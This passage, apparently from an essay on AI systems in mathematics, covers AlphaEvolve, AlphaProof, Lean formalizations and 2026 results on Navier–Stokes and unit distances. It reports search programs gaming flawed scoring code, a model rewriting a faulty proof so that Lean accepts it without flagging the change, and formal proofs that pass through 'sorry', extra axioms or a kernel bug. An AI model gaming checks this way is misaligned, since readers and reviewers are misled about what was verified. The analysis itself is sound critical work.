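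For the related Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve proposed complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument and got a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous best. Terence Tao, one of the team, wrote this up as a separate paper. So a program can help mathematicians even if they discard most of it.

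Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They doubt it suits problems that need a deep new insight.

### High scores without insight

The team first tried to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself never becomes small. Their scoring program estimated the overlap numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept producing very jagged functions that got impossibly high scores because of errors in the estimate. The team saw similar loopholes elsewhere, for example when a program checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. They recommend searching only simple step functions for problems like the first one.

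A valid record can also be uninformative. In another problem about functions, the previous best score was 0.88922 and the theoretical limit was 1. AlphaEvolve eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps, which Georgiev and colleagues describe as "highly irregular and difficult to plot". Mathematicians can compute its score but have not found a pattern in the steps.

Other programs work only for the size they were scored on. Ellenberg and colleagues mention a FunSearch program that places points on a 9×9 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. It does poorly on larger grids.

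### The hypercube program

The clearest case of people turning a program into mathematics began in autumn 2025 with a question about permutations, the possible orderings of $n$ items. Mathematicians arrange the orderings in a network, with an arrow from one to another if swapping two items turns the first into the second and increases the number of pairs that are out of order. The interval between two orderings consists of every ordering on a path from the first to the second. Some intervals have the shape of a hypercube, which generalizes the square and the cube to any dimension.

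Ellenberg and colleagues looked for pairs of orderings with a large "d-invariant", a number that roughly measures how complex the interval between them is. If the interval is a hypercube, the d-invariant is its dimension. Their best construction by hand gave $2n - 4$ for even $n$. They scored AlphaEvolve's programs on every $n$ from 10 to 50 and prompted it for a general construction instead of a search. After several hours, the programs were only slightly better than the human construction. After a night, one produced values that grew faster than any fixed multiple of $n$.

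Williamson, a member of the team, recalls that the program performed well but the team did not know why, and that their job was to "decompile" it into something with human meaning. This took several days. Much of the code did nothing useful. One routine almost never ran, and another searched through a large class of constructions but always chose the same one. Quanta Magazine reports that the program had about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when $n$ was a power of 2.

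Those few lines reversed binary digits. With eight items, the positions run from 0 to 7, and each number has three binary digits. Position 1 is 001, which reversed is 100, or 4, so item 4 goes there. Doing this for every position gives the ordering 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second ordering of the pair is the same list backwards.

The team could then explain why the interval between them is a hypercube. An ordering can be drawn on an 8×8 board, with one mark in each row and column to show which item is in which position. The interval contains exactly the orderings that have one mark in every block when the board is divided into 2×4 blocks, and also when it is divided into 4×2 blocks. The board can also be divided into larger blocks of 2×8, 4×4 or 8×2 squares, and there are twelve of these in total. Each contains two marks, which can be in either of two arrangements. These twelve choices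 are independent and together determine the ordering, so the orderings form the corners of a 12-dimensional hypercube.

The same argument works for every $n = 2^m$ and gives a hypercube of dimension $m2^{m-1}$. For 1,024 items, the dimension is 5,120, compared with 2,044 from the construction by hand. No hypercube in this network can have more than twice that dimension.

The ingredients were familiar. The team already had this pair of orderings for eight items but had not noticed the binary rule. Researchers in numerical integration and mathematical finance had studied the same class of orderings for other purposes. That work does not appear in AlphaEvolve's logs, but bit reversal does. Some earlier programs had used bit reversal, and a different scoring rule would have kept them, but they were eliminated because they scored badly when $n$ was not a power of 2.

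### When a program explains

If the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it, the program is just a recipe. It becomes an explanation when someone can extract a reason from it that also covers cases nobody has run. The hypercube program meets this standard, although the team had to supply the explanation, which is the argument about blocks and marks. Moradifam describes this as a shift in the mathematician's role from builder to interpreter.

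A short program can still be hard to understand. The function behind the 2.2202 bound for cap sets has only about fifteen lines, but it takes powers of 0.95 and 0.02, and nothing in the code shows why those numbers should work. The symmetry explains how the search could reach such a large set, but not why this function succeeds.

A construction can also score better without offering a better explanation. One of the 67 problems was to overlap thin triangles pointing in different directions so that they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve found irregular arrangements that beat a known human construction for particular numbers of triangles. When the team asked it for a readable rule that worked for any number of triangles, its attempts fell short of the human construction until the team suggested that construction as a starting point.

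Ellenberg and colleagues think it is probably no coincidence that their program was readable, worked for infinitely many sizes and improved on earlier results by more than a small margin. A simple rule can produce all three, whereas a small gain at one size may come from a peculiarity of that size rather than a general pattern.

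## AlphaProof: proofs found by search in a formal language

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produce mathematical objects, but someone still has to prove things about those objects. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024, searches for proofs and writes them in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

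### The search

Each point in a Lean proof has a list of facts one may assume and a list of goals still to prove. A tactic, one of Lean's higher-level commands, changes these lists. AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game like AlphaTensor's, with tactics as the moves. The game ends when no goals remain.

As in AlphaTensor, a neural network guides the search, here by suggesting tactics. The search tries these in Lean and discards any that cause errors. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proofs, the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest.

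AlphaProof needed a large stock of statements to practise on because proofs, unlike chess games, have no common starting position from which AlphaZero's method of learning from the rules alone could begin. The team used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong; in a test on 50 Olympiad problems, 60% were right at the first attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean accepts a proof or a disproof, the network trains on its steps.

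For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training while it tries to solve them. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practises on them alongside the original. Hubert and colleagues took the idea from the mathematician George Pólya, who advised people stuck on a problem to try a related one.

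### What came from people

Unlike AlphaTensor, AlphaProof did not train from scratch.

| Training material | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematical text | about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) | mostly people |
| Proof steps from Mathlib | about 300,000 | people |
| Problem statements | about 1 million, which became 80 million in Lean | people, with machine translation |
| Proof steps from solved statements | a store of 60 million | AlphaProof's own search |

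In the main phase of training, 90% of the proof steps came from AlphaProof's own proofs and 10% from Mathlib. The team had also kept Lean code out of the general training text. AlphaProof's habits in writing Lean therefore come in large part from its own search. But the tactics it uses are programs that people wrote, and nearly all the theorems it can cite are in Mathlib.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to attempt three problems worth seven points each. In 2024, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. For each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem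 6.

AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and each took two to three days of training on variants. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five contestants solved it. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, number 4. Neither system solved problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. The combined score of 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged AlphaProof's three proofs by the official rules and gave them full marks.

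### Problem 6, solved by people and by AlphaProof

Problem 6 is about functions $f$ that turn each fraction into a fraction. For every $x$ and $y$, at least one of these equations must hold:

$$f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y \quad\text{or}\quad f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).$$

The problem is to find how many different values $f(r) + f(-r)$ can take as $r$ varies. The answer is at most two.

A human solution builds up general facts about $f$:

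1. If $y = x$, both equations become $f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x)$.
2. The function never takes the same value twice. Suppose $f(x) = f(y)$. By step 1, the left side of the first equation is then $x + f(x)$, so the equation becomes $x + f(x) = f(x) + y$ and $x = y$. The second equation leads to the same conclusion.
3. Step 1 with $x = 0$ gives $f(f(0)) = f(0)$, so by step 2, $f(0) = 0$.
4. Now let $x = -f(y)$. The first equation becomes $0 = f(-f(y)) + y$. The second becomes $f(f(-f(y)) + y) = 0$, and since only 0 has the value 0, this also gives $f(-f(y)) + y = 0$. So $f(-f(y)) = -y$ for every $y$.

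The rest of the proof supposes that $f(r) + f(-r)$ takes two different nonzero values and uses step 4 to derive a contradiction. The sum can therefore take only the value 0 and at most one other. Both can occur, for example if $f(x)$ is $x$ rounded down, minus the part that rounding removed. Then $f(r) + f(-r)$ is 0 for whole numbers and −2 for all other fractions. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6*, a version that follows the official solution, adds that there are at most two values in any commutative group, meaning any system in which addition and subtraction obey the usual rules. The reasoning uses no other property of fractions.

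According to the blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof's proof, by contrast, does not seem to establish any general facts about $f$. It applies the two equations repeatedly, producing a very long series of cases, and eliminates them one by one. The post calls this about as low a "low road" as a solution could take. DeepMind's Lean experts added comments, so a patient reader can follow each case, but will not learn a fact like step 4 that might be useful in another problem.

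### Familiar ideas in strange code

AlphaProof's solution to problem 2 is much closer to a human one. The problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n + b$ and $b^n + a$ stays the same for all large $n$. The only such pair is $a = b = 1$.

The trick is to look at remainders on division by $ab + 1$. As $n$ grows, the remainders of $a^n$ and $b^n$ both return to 1 at regular intervals. One step before that, $a^n$ behaves like $1/a$. Since $1/a + b = (1 + ab)/a$, the number $ab + 1$ divides $a^n + b$, and by the same reasoning it divides $b^n + a$. It therefore divides their greatest common divisor. That divisor is constant for large $n$, so $ab + 1$ divides both numbers for every large $n$. When the remainders of $a^n$ and $b^n$ return to 1, the two numbers have the same remainders as $1 + b$ and $1 + a$. So $ab + 1$ divides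 both $1 + b$ and $1 + a$, which is possible only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1.

AlphaProof also used $ab + 1$, and according to the blog post, its argument more or less matches the nicest official solution. The only oddity in its reasoning is that it first worked out what would follow if $ab + 1$ divided the greatest common divisor, and only then proved that it does.

The code is far stranger. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a thread Wieser (2024) started on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Floris van Doorn called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The solution to problem 2 opens with induction, a method for proving a claim for every whole number in turn, but applies it to the number 12, written as (10)+2. The whole proof then takes place in the first case, and the remaining case is trivial. Van Doorn thought a student who did this would probably still get full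 marks.

The same mixture appears in a proof from the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, for a problem from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. The problem gives $f(x) + f(1 - 1/x) = \arctan x$ and asks for the integral of $f$ from 0 to 1. Replacing $x$ by $1 - 1/x$ three times leads back to $x$, which gives three equations that one can solve for $f$. AlphaProof's proof starts from this solution but later splits into two cases, depending on whether any real numbers exist.

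One participant in the forum thread compared such steps to the pointless moves that the Go program AlphaGo made once it was winning. AlphaProof's training penalizes extra tactics, but the search stops at the first complete proof, so harmless detours stay in the proof. Kim Morrison, another participant, thought the syntax looked more like the result of self-play against Lean than of reading human proofs, and was a little worried about whether future AI and human mathematicians would understand each other. The training mixture supports Morrison's view of the style, but the ideas in problem 2 and the Putnam problem are ones people use.

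### Does it matter which language a system writes in?

According to the blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO*, Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in July 2025, and an OpenAI system did about as well. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved five of that year's six problems in Lean, so systems could do very well in either ordinary language or a formal one.

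Some of the difference between a Lean proof and an ordinary one is only presentation. Jason Rute suggested in Wieser's thread that language models could already tidy AlphaProof's code. This might be enough for problem 2, since removing the false induction and reordering the steps would leave a proof much like a person's. But Jason Gross pointed out that improving a proof can be as hard as finding one. In principle, one could prove Fermat's Last Theorem for numbers up to $10^{100}$ by checking every case, but tidying that proof would not turn it into Wiles's. Problem 6 has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because someone would have to find the general facts about $f$ to get from AlphaProof's cases to the human solution.

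A proof written in ordinary language may lack such facts too. *alphaproof and the imo*, which predates the 2025 contest, reports that language models also tended to work laboriously through cases. It suggests that both kinds of system did this because training rewarded them for reaching a correct result, not for how they reached it. If so, asking for a readable proof may produce clearer sentences without a better idea.

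AI systems have also translated research results from ordinary language into Lean. An agent built on Gemini Deep Think, working in ordinary language, solved a problem that Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, about when a certain infinite sum must be irrational. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how another system then turned the published paper into 8,513 lines of Lean, with 111 lemmas and theorems. The Lean version made the result more secure, but the solution already existed.

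The choice of language has a clearer effect on which problems a system can attempt. Problem 5 of the 2024 Olympiad asks for the best strategy for a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. It needs almost no mathematical background, yet experts failed to express it in Lean on the first day. People reason naturally about strategies, but a Lean statement must define exactly what the snail knows after each attempt and how that determines its next one. Similarly, Gemini correctly translated 81% of algebra problems into Lean but only 33% of combinatorics problems. Lean was not the only obstacle, though, because the language models in the blog post's ordinary-language tests made no progress on the snail problem either.

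### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

In the 2024 forum thread, Buzzard said that AlphaProof was not ready for research mathematics. Myers thought it was still worth trying on unsolved problems, because a list of 1,000 would probably include a few with simple solutions that people had missed. Will Sawin suggested using the online list of problems posed by Erdős.

Google DeepMind did this with a successor, AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that the system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it was tried on, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns.

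In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini writes a proof in Lean with gaps, revises it using Lean's error messages, and can call AlphaProof to fill a gap. Other copies of Gemini rank the unfinished proofs by how clear, plausible and novel they are, and further attempts start from the highest-ranked ones. So the search somewhat favors clear proofs, unlike AlphaProof's, although the final test is still whether Lean accepts the proof.

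One of the nine problems concerns sums of two numbers, the first written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question was whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to $N$ once $N$ is large. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they do not, because for some large values of $N$ the share is as close to zero as one likes. This proof and another of the solutions use tools that number theorists already know. The first uses powers of 3 that are nearly equal to powers of 4, and the other combines the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result about remainders, with sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers.

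People can read and use at least some of the results. Aarhus University reports that its mathematician Gergely Bérczi checked solutions and helped write the proofs in ordinary language. In optimization, AlphaProof Nexus found a new schedule of step sizes and proved that it makes a known algorithm converge faster than earlier work had shown. The team rewrote the proof as an ordinary paper, and other researchers have since extended the result.

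### How far the successes depend on human concepts

Tsoukalas and colleagues say the successes are concentrated in areas such as combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems often break into manageable parts. This pattern fits a system that relies on concepts and theorems people have already added to the library. But most Erdős problems and integer-sequence conjectures come from combinatorics and number theory, and the team does not report how success rates vary with Mathlib's coverage. In algebraic geometry, AlphaProof Nexus solved two of the four open problems it tried, one of which had been open for about 15 years.

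AlphaProof offers more direct evidence of dependence on the library. It could not attempt Olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked concepts, such as the incircle of a triangle, needed to state many of the problems. Buzzard made the same point in 2024 about his own part of number theory, where Lean was far from being able even to state the interesting conjectures. AlphaProof Nexus can introduce its own definitions during a proof, but Tsoukalas and colleagues consider it unable to solve problems that need extensive new theory.

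They also tested how much each part of the system contributed to the nine Erdős solutions. A simple agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with feedback from Lean, solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof on its own solved none, at least without its training on variants. Smaller versions of Gemini also failed, so general ability mattered as well as access to Lean. The nine solutions therefore needed only Lean and a general-purpose language model, and one would expect such a model to use familiar number theory.

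## Sphere packing and Navier–Stokes: what a proof checked in Lean does and does not give

Autoformalization had an early success in 2026 with sphere packing, where the original proof was human and readable.

### From a readable proof to 200,000 lines

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions in 2016, and soon afterwards she and four colleagues solved it in 24. The best arrangement in eight dimensions, the E8 lattice, fills $\pi^4/384$ of space, or about 25%.

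Her proof uses a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003, in which a single well-chosen function $f$ rules out denser packings. The function must equal 1 at the origin and be zero or negative at distance $r$ or more from it. Its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves, must also equal 1 at the origin and must never be negative. Suppose the centres of balls of radius $r/2$ form a regular grid $\Lambda$, with one centre for each volume $V$ of space. For well-behaved functions, a classical formula of Poisson's then gives

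$$\sum_{x \in \Lambda} f(x) = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{y \in \Lambda^*} \hat f(y),$$

where $\Lambda^*$ is a second grid determined by the first. Centres are at least $r$ apart, so on the left only $f(0)$ is positive and the sum is at most 1. On the right no term is negative, so the sum is at least $1/V$. Therefore $V$ is at least 1, which limits how tightly the balls can fit. A similar argument covers irregular packings. Viazovska's achievement was to find a function for which this limit is exactly the density of E8. She built it from modular forms, the symmetric functions that also appear in Wiles's proof.

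In March 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof in Lean, and others joined them. The project's blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language, breaks the proof into small lemmas, shows which depend on which, and links them to the Lean code. It lets people who don't know Lean follow the argument, and lets volunteers work on one lemma without mastering the rest.

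Gauss, an AI system from the company Math Inc., built on this work and completed the eight-dimensional formalization in early 2026. The company announced the 24-dimensional formalization about a week after the eight-dimensional one. According to Hales, that project produced about 500,000 lines of Lean, which pruning later reduced to about 200,000. Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, the three-dimensional case, also took about 500,000 lines to formalize, but people spent about 20 work-years on them. Formal proofs written by people can therefore also be very long. Gauss added speed and a mechanical check of theorems that mathematicians already accepted.

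Even after pruning, the code is about 8% as long as Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines. Mathlib's maintainers want each result in a form that other proofs can use. A one-off formalization may prove a fact only for the function it needs, while the maintainers would want it proved for a whole class of functions. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the work of turning one-off formalizations into library code "canonization". It is slow, and it can change the definitions and sometimes even the statement of the theorem.

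### Bessis's warning

The strongest argument that such code adds little to mathematics comes from *The fall of the theorem economy* by David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company. He argues that mathematicians have always valued new concepts but given out jobs and prizes for theorems. This worked because a person could rarely settle a hard conjecture without inventing a concept. A machine may be able to do so, in which case a proof of the conjecture is no longer evidence that anyone has gained an idea.

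Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, Mathlib, and an unintelligible one that he calls "Mathslop", containing results that are certainly true but that no human has understood. He also thinks there is little reward for making the code usable, because Math Inc. already got the credit for the first formalization of a theorem of this calibre. Patrick Massot, a formalization expert whom Bessis quotes, feared that companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and that mathematicians would never get the understanding they had hoped formalization would bring.

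Formalization has helped people understand proofs before. Johan Commelin's team verified a theorem of Scholze's, and Scholze, in a remark quoted by Lean, called the software "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". But this example supports Bessis as much as it answers him, because people did that formalization themselves, and nobody gains that understanding if a machine does the work alone.

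For sphere packing, the loss is smaller than Bessis's language suggests, because anyone who wants to know why E8 is optimal can still read Viazovska's paper. Bessis's warning applies more strongly to theorems that have no human proof. He imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he did not expect exactly that, and the proof released in November 2026 was more than eight times as long. He also wrote that the AI models of early 2026 could barely canonize, but he expects later systems to surpass people at it.

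### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure and $\nu$ is its viscosity, or internal friction. $f$ is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

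The Millennium Prize problem is whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth must remain smooth forever. Either a proof that it must or an example of a flow that breaks down would win the prize. An outside force may help cause the breakdown, provided the force is also smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of breakdown, in which the velocity becomes infinite after a finite time for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force. The fluid fills all of space, so the breakdown is not caused by a wall. The result has no immediate practical use because the equations treat a fluid as infinitely divisible, whereas real fluids consist of molecules.

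The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who work with pencil and paper. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it by writing the equation as $N(u) = f$, where $N$ stands for everything the equation does to the flow. Suppose one already has a flow $u_{lo}$ driven by a force $f_{lo}$. One adds a correction $u_{hi}$ that varies over much shorter distances and begins close to the moment of breakdown:

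$$N(u_{lo} + u_{hi}) = f_{lo} + f_{hi}.$$

The hard part is choosing a fairly large $u_{hi}$ that needs only a very small extra force $f_{hi}$. Repeating this infinitely often, with ever finer corrections, can make the velocity infinite while the total force stays smooth. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had succeeded with a version of this method for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity ($\nu = 0$). The remaining obstacle was that their total force was not smooth.

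Two groups got past it in the late summer of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used several AI models to show that solutions to the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of their progress inspired its own attempt on Navier–Stokes, in which about 10,000 AI agents produced a proof after 88 hours. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with the company's models, and accounts of what happened differ. Either way, OpenAI did not discover the strategy independently. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

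The proof is therefore continuous with human mathematics, but its legibility was less clear when it appeared. Soon afterwards, Gamburd wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that the proof had 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and that nobody had publicly reported reading the text in full. Gamburd thought that people presumably could read it, unlike a proof too intricate for anyone to take in during a lifetime.

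### Two different proofs of the same theorem

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the 616,000 lines of Lean do not certify the 166 pages. The Lean code proves the theorem, but partly by a different argument.

They begin with a school-level example, the theorem that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot instead used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code passed might think it had confirmed the faulty proof.

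In OpenAI's paper, one step takes a smooth function $F$ and finds another function, $N^{-1}F$, whose rate of change in a certain direction is $F$. (This $N$ is not the one above.) The step then limits how large the new function can be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{paper:} \quad & \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \\
\text{Lean:} \quad & \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}
\end{aligned}
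$$

Here $\|F\|_{C^m}$ is the largest size reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The paper's estimate controls $m$ derivatives of the new function using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The Lean estimate uses $m+5$, so it assumes more about $F$ and is weaker.

A second, deeper mismatch is in how the paper and the Lean code bound the effect of the pressure, a step in showing that two solutions must coincide. The paper uses a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean code instead uses the Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function by its derivatives, and gets a different bound that also depends on how steeply the velocity changes. Because the Sobolev inequality is a standard tool, the Lean version of this step is as continuous with human mathematics as the paper's. GPT-6 Astra also reported both mismatches, taking about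 three minutes on each, while checking them by hand was slow and delicate.

The mismatch arises because the Lean version has to prove the theorem but doesn't have to follow the written argument. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a second model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the Lean version in 17 hours. A system doing this job revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

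The theorem doesn't depend on the stronger estimate, because the Lean proof needs only the weaker one, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong. But Lean checked only the code, which hardly anyone will read. Readers who want the ideas must rely on the paper, which still needs ordinary refereeing. An English translation of the code would need checking too. The three mathematicians also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No method can therefore work for every text, but people can still compare one paper with its code.

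### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have already been retracted because of a sign error. The following month, Buzzard set out four questions in his Xena post to ask before trusting an AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026) lists them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

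1. *Does the formal statement match the informal one?* Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem fails because it lets the numbers be zero. A statement can also be true and still not be the one intended. One of OpenAI's papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture itself. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that never stated the main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did.
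2. *Does the code compile?* For the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. He could vouch for the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* Code can compile with a gap in it, marked by the word `sorry`, or with an extra axiom that assumes what it should prove. It can also change a definition so that the statement becomes trivial. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool that checks for such tricks by comparing the proof with a separate, trusted copy of the statement.
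4. *Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?* In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it used a flaw in the kernel, which the developers patched within an hour of the bug report. An older version of an independent checker had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug of its own. A single command now reruns a proof through four additional kernels, according to de Moura.

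Buzzard had no reason to expect the October results to fail these tests, but many had not yet undergone all four. A proof can also pass all four while its accompanying paper is wrong, because the first test compares the code's statement with the paper's, but none compares their arguments.

### A readable proof for the Euler equations

Alpöge and Buckmaster's work shows that a verified proof can still need a lot of work before people can read it. Lean had accepted their Euler proof by 22 August 2026, but Buckmaster called the first version he saw the most horrendous proof he had ever read. They spent the next weeks rewriting, then published early because of the news about OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the three papers was "AI slop". Yet he was already able to explain the main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Tao thinks the work is valuable mainly because it highlights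 such ideas, and he regards solving the problem as a proxy for that.

In November the two of them, with Matei Coiculescu, released a proof of a stronger kind of result, that a fluid without viscosity can break down from a smooth start with no outside force ($f = 0$). They had heavy help from AI, and the proof comes with a Lean version, but they wrote it for people to read. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks it as the most digested of three results announced that day. He ranks second Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof that Navier–Stokes flows can also break down without a force. Its strategy is clear. They compute an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The paper still needs a proper rewrite, however. The proof of the Generalized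 Riemann Hypothesis, which existed only in Lean, ranks last.

All three results relied heavily on AI and have Lean proofs, so neither AI nor Lean explains why the Euler proof is easier to read. It is easier because its authors worked to make it readable, and mathematicians now face less pressure to do that work first. Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Lean has become a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing a version others can understand.

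## The unit distance, primitive set and Jacobian results: three surprises that specialists could follow

Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks making their Euler proof readable. Specialists understood three earlier results from 2026 much faster. General-purpose language models found all three: a proof about divisibility in April, a counterexample about points in the plane in May, and a counterexample about polynomials in July.

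### Points one unit apart

If one draws $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n - 1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$. Between grid points with whole-number coordinates, there are 16 possible steps of length $\sqrt{65}$, because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$ and one can swap the coordinates or change their signs. If one shrinks the grid so that this length becomes one unit, every point away from the edges has 16 others at distance one, for a total of about $8n$ pairs.

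Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946. He got $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ pairs, for some constant $c$, by choosing the best distance for each grid size. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and most experts agreed.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not built it for mathematics.

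### How number theory enters

The link to number theory is already present in Erdős's grid. One can treat the point $(a, b)$ as the complex number $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. If $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, this is called a Gaussian integer. Its squared length is $(a+bi)(a-bi)$, so looking for steps of length $\sqrt{65}$ means looking for ways to factor 65. Its prime factors 5 and 13 both split further:

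$$5 = (2+i)(2-i), \qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i).$$

Taking one factor from each pair gives $(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i$ or $(2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$, which are two of the 16 steps. Each additional prime that splits like this doubles the number of steps. But it also makes them longer, so the grid has to be bigger, and the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, built from number fields. A number field is formed by adding a root of a polynomial to the fractions, as adding $i$ gives the Gaussian case. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify an element, which is two for $a + bi$. In a suitable field of degree $2f$, a single prime can split into $f$ pairs of factors instead of one pair. Choosing one factor from each pair gives $2^f$ combinations from that prime alone.

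The points also come from these fields. The whole numbers of such a field form a regular grid in a space with $f$ complex dimensions. The proof takes the part of this grid inside a bounded window and projects it onto the plane by keeping only one of the $f$ coordinates. Because the fields have a special symmetry, a step of length one in this coordinate has length one in all the others too, so most such steps do not lead far outside the window.

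As $f$ grows, the number of points in the window and the number of steps both grow exponentially, so the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of points. Erdős's grids could not achieve this. Some combinations of factors are lost because they don't correspond to a number in the field, and these losses also grow with $f$. But a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s gives an infinite sequence of fields in which the losses stay small enough to preserve this growth.

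### Why people had missed it

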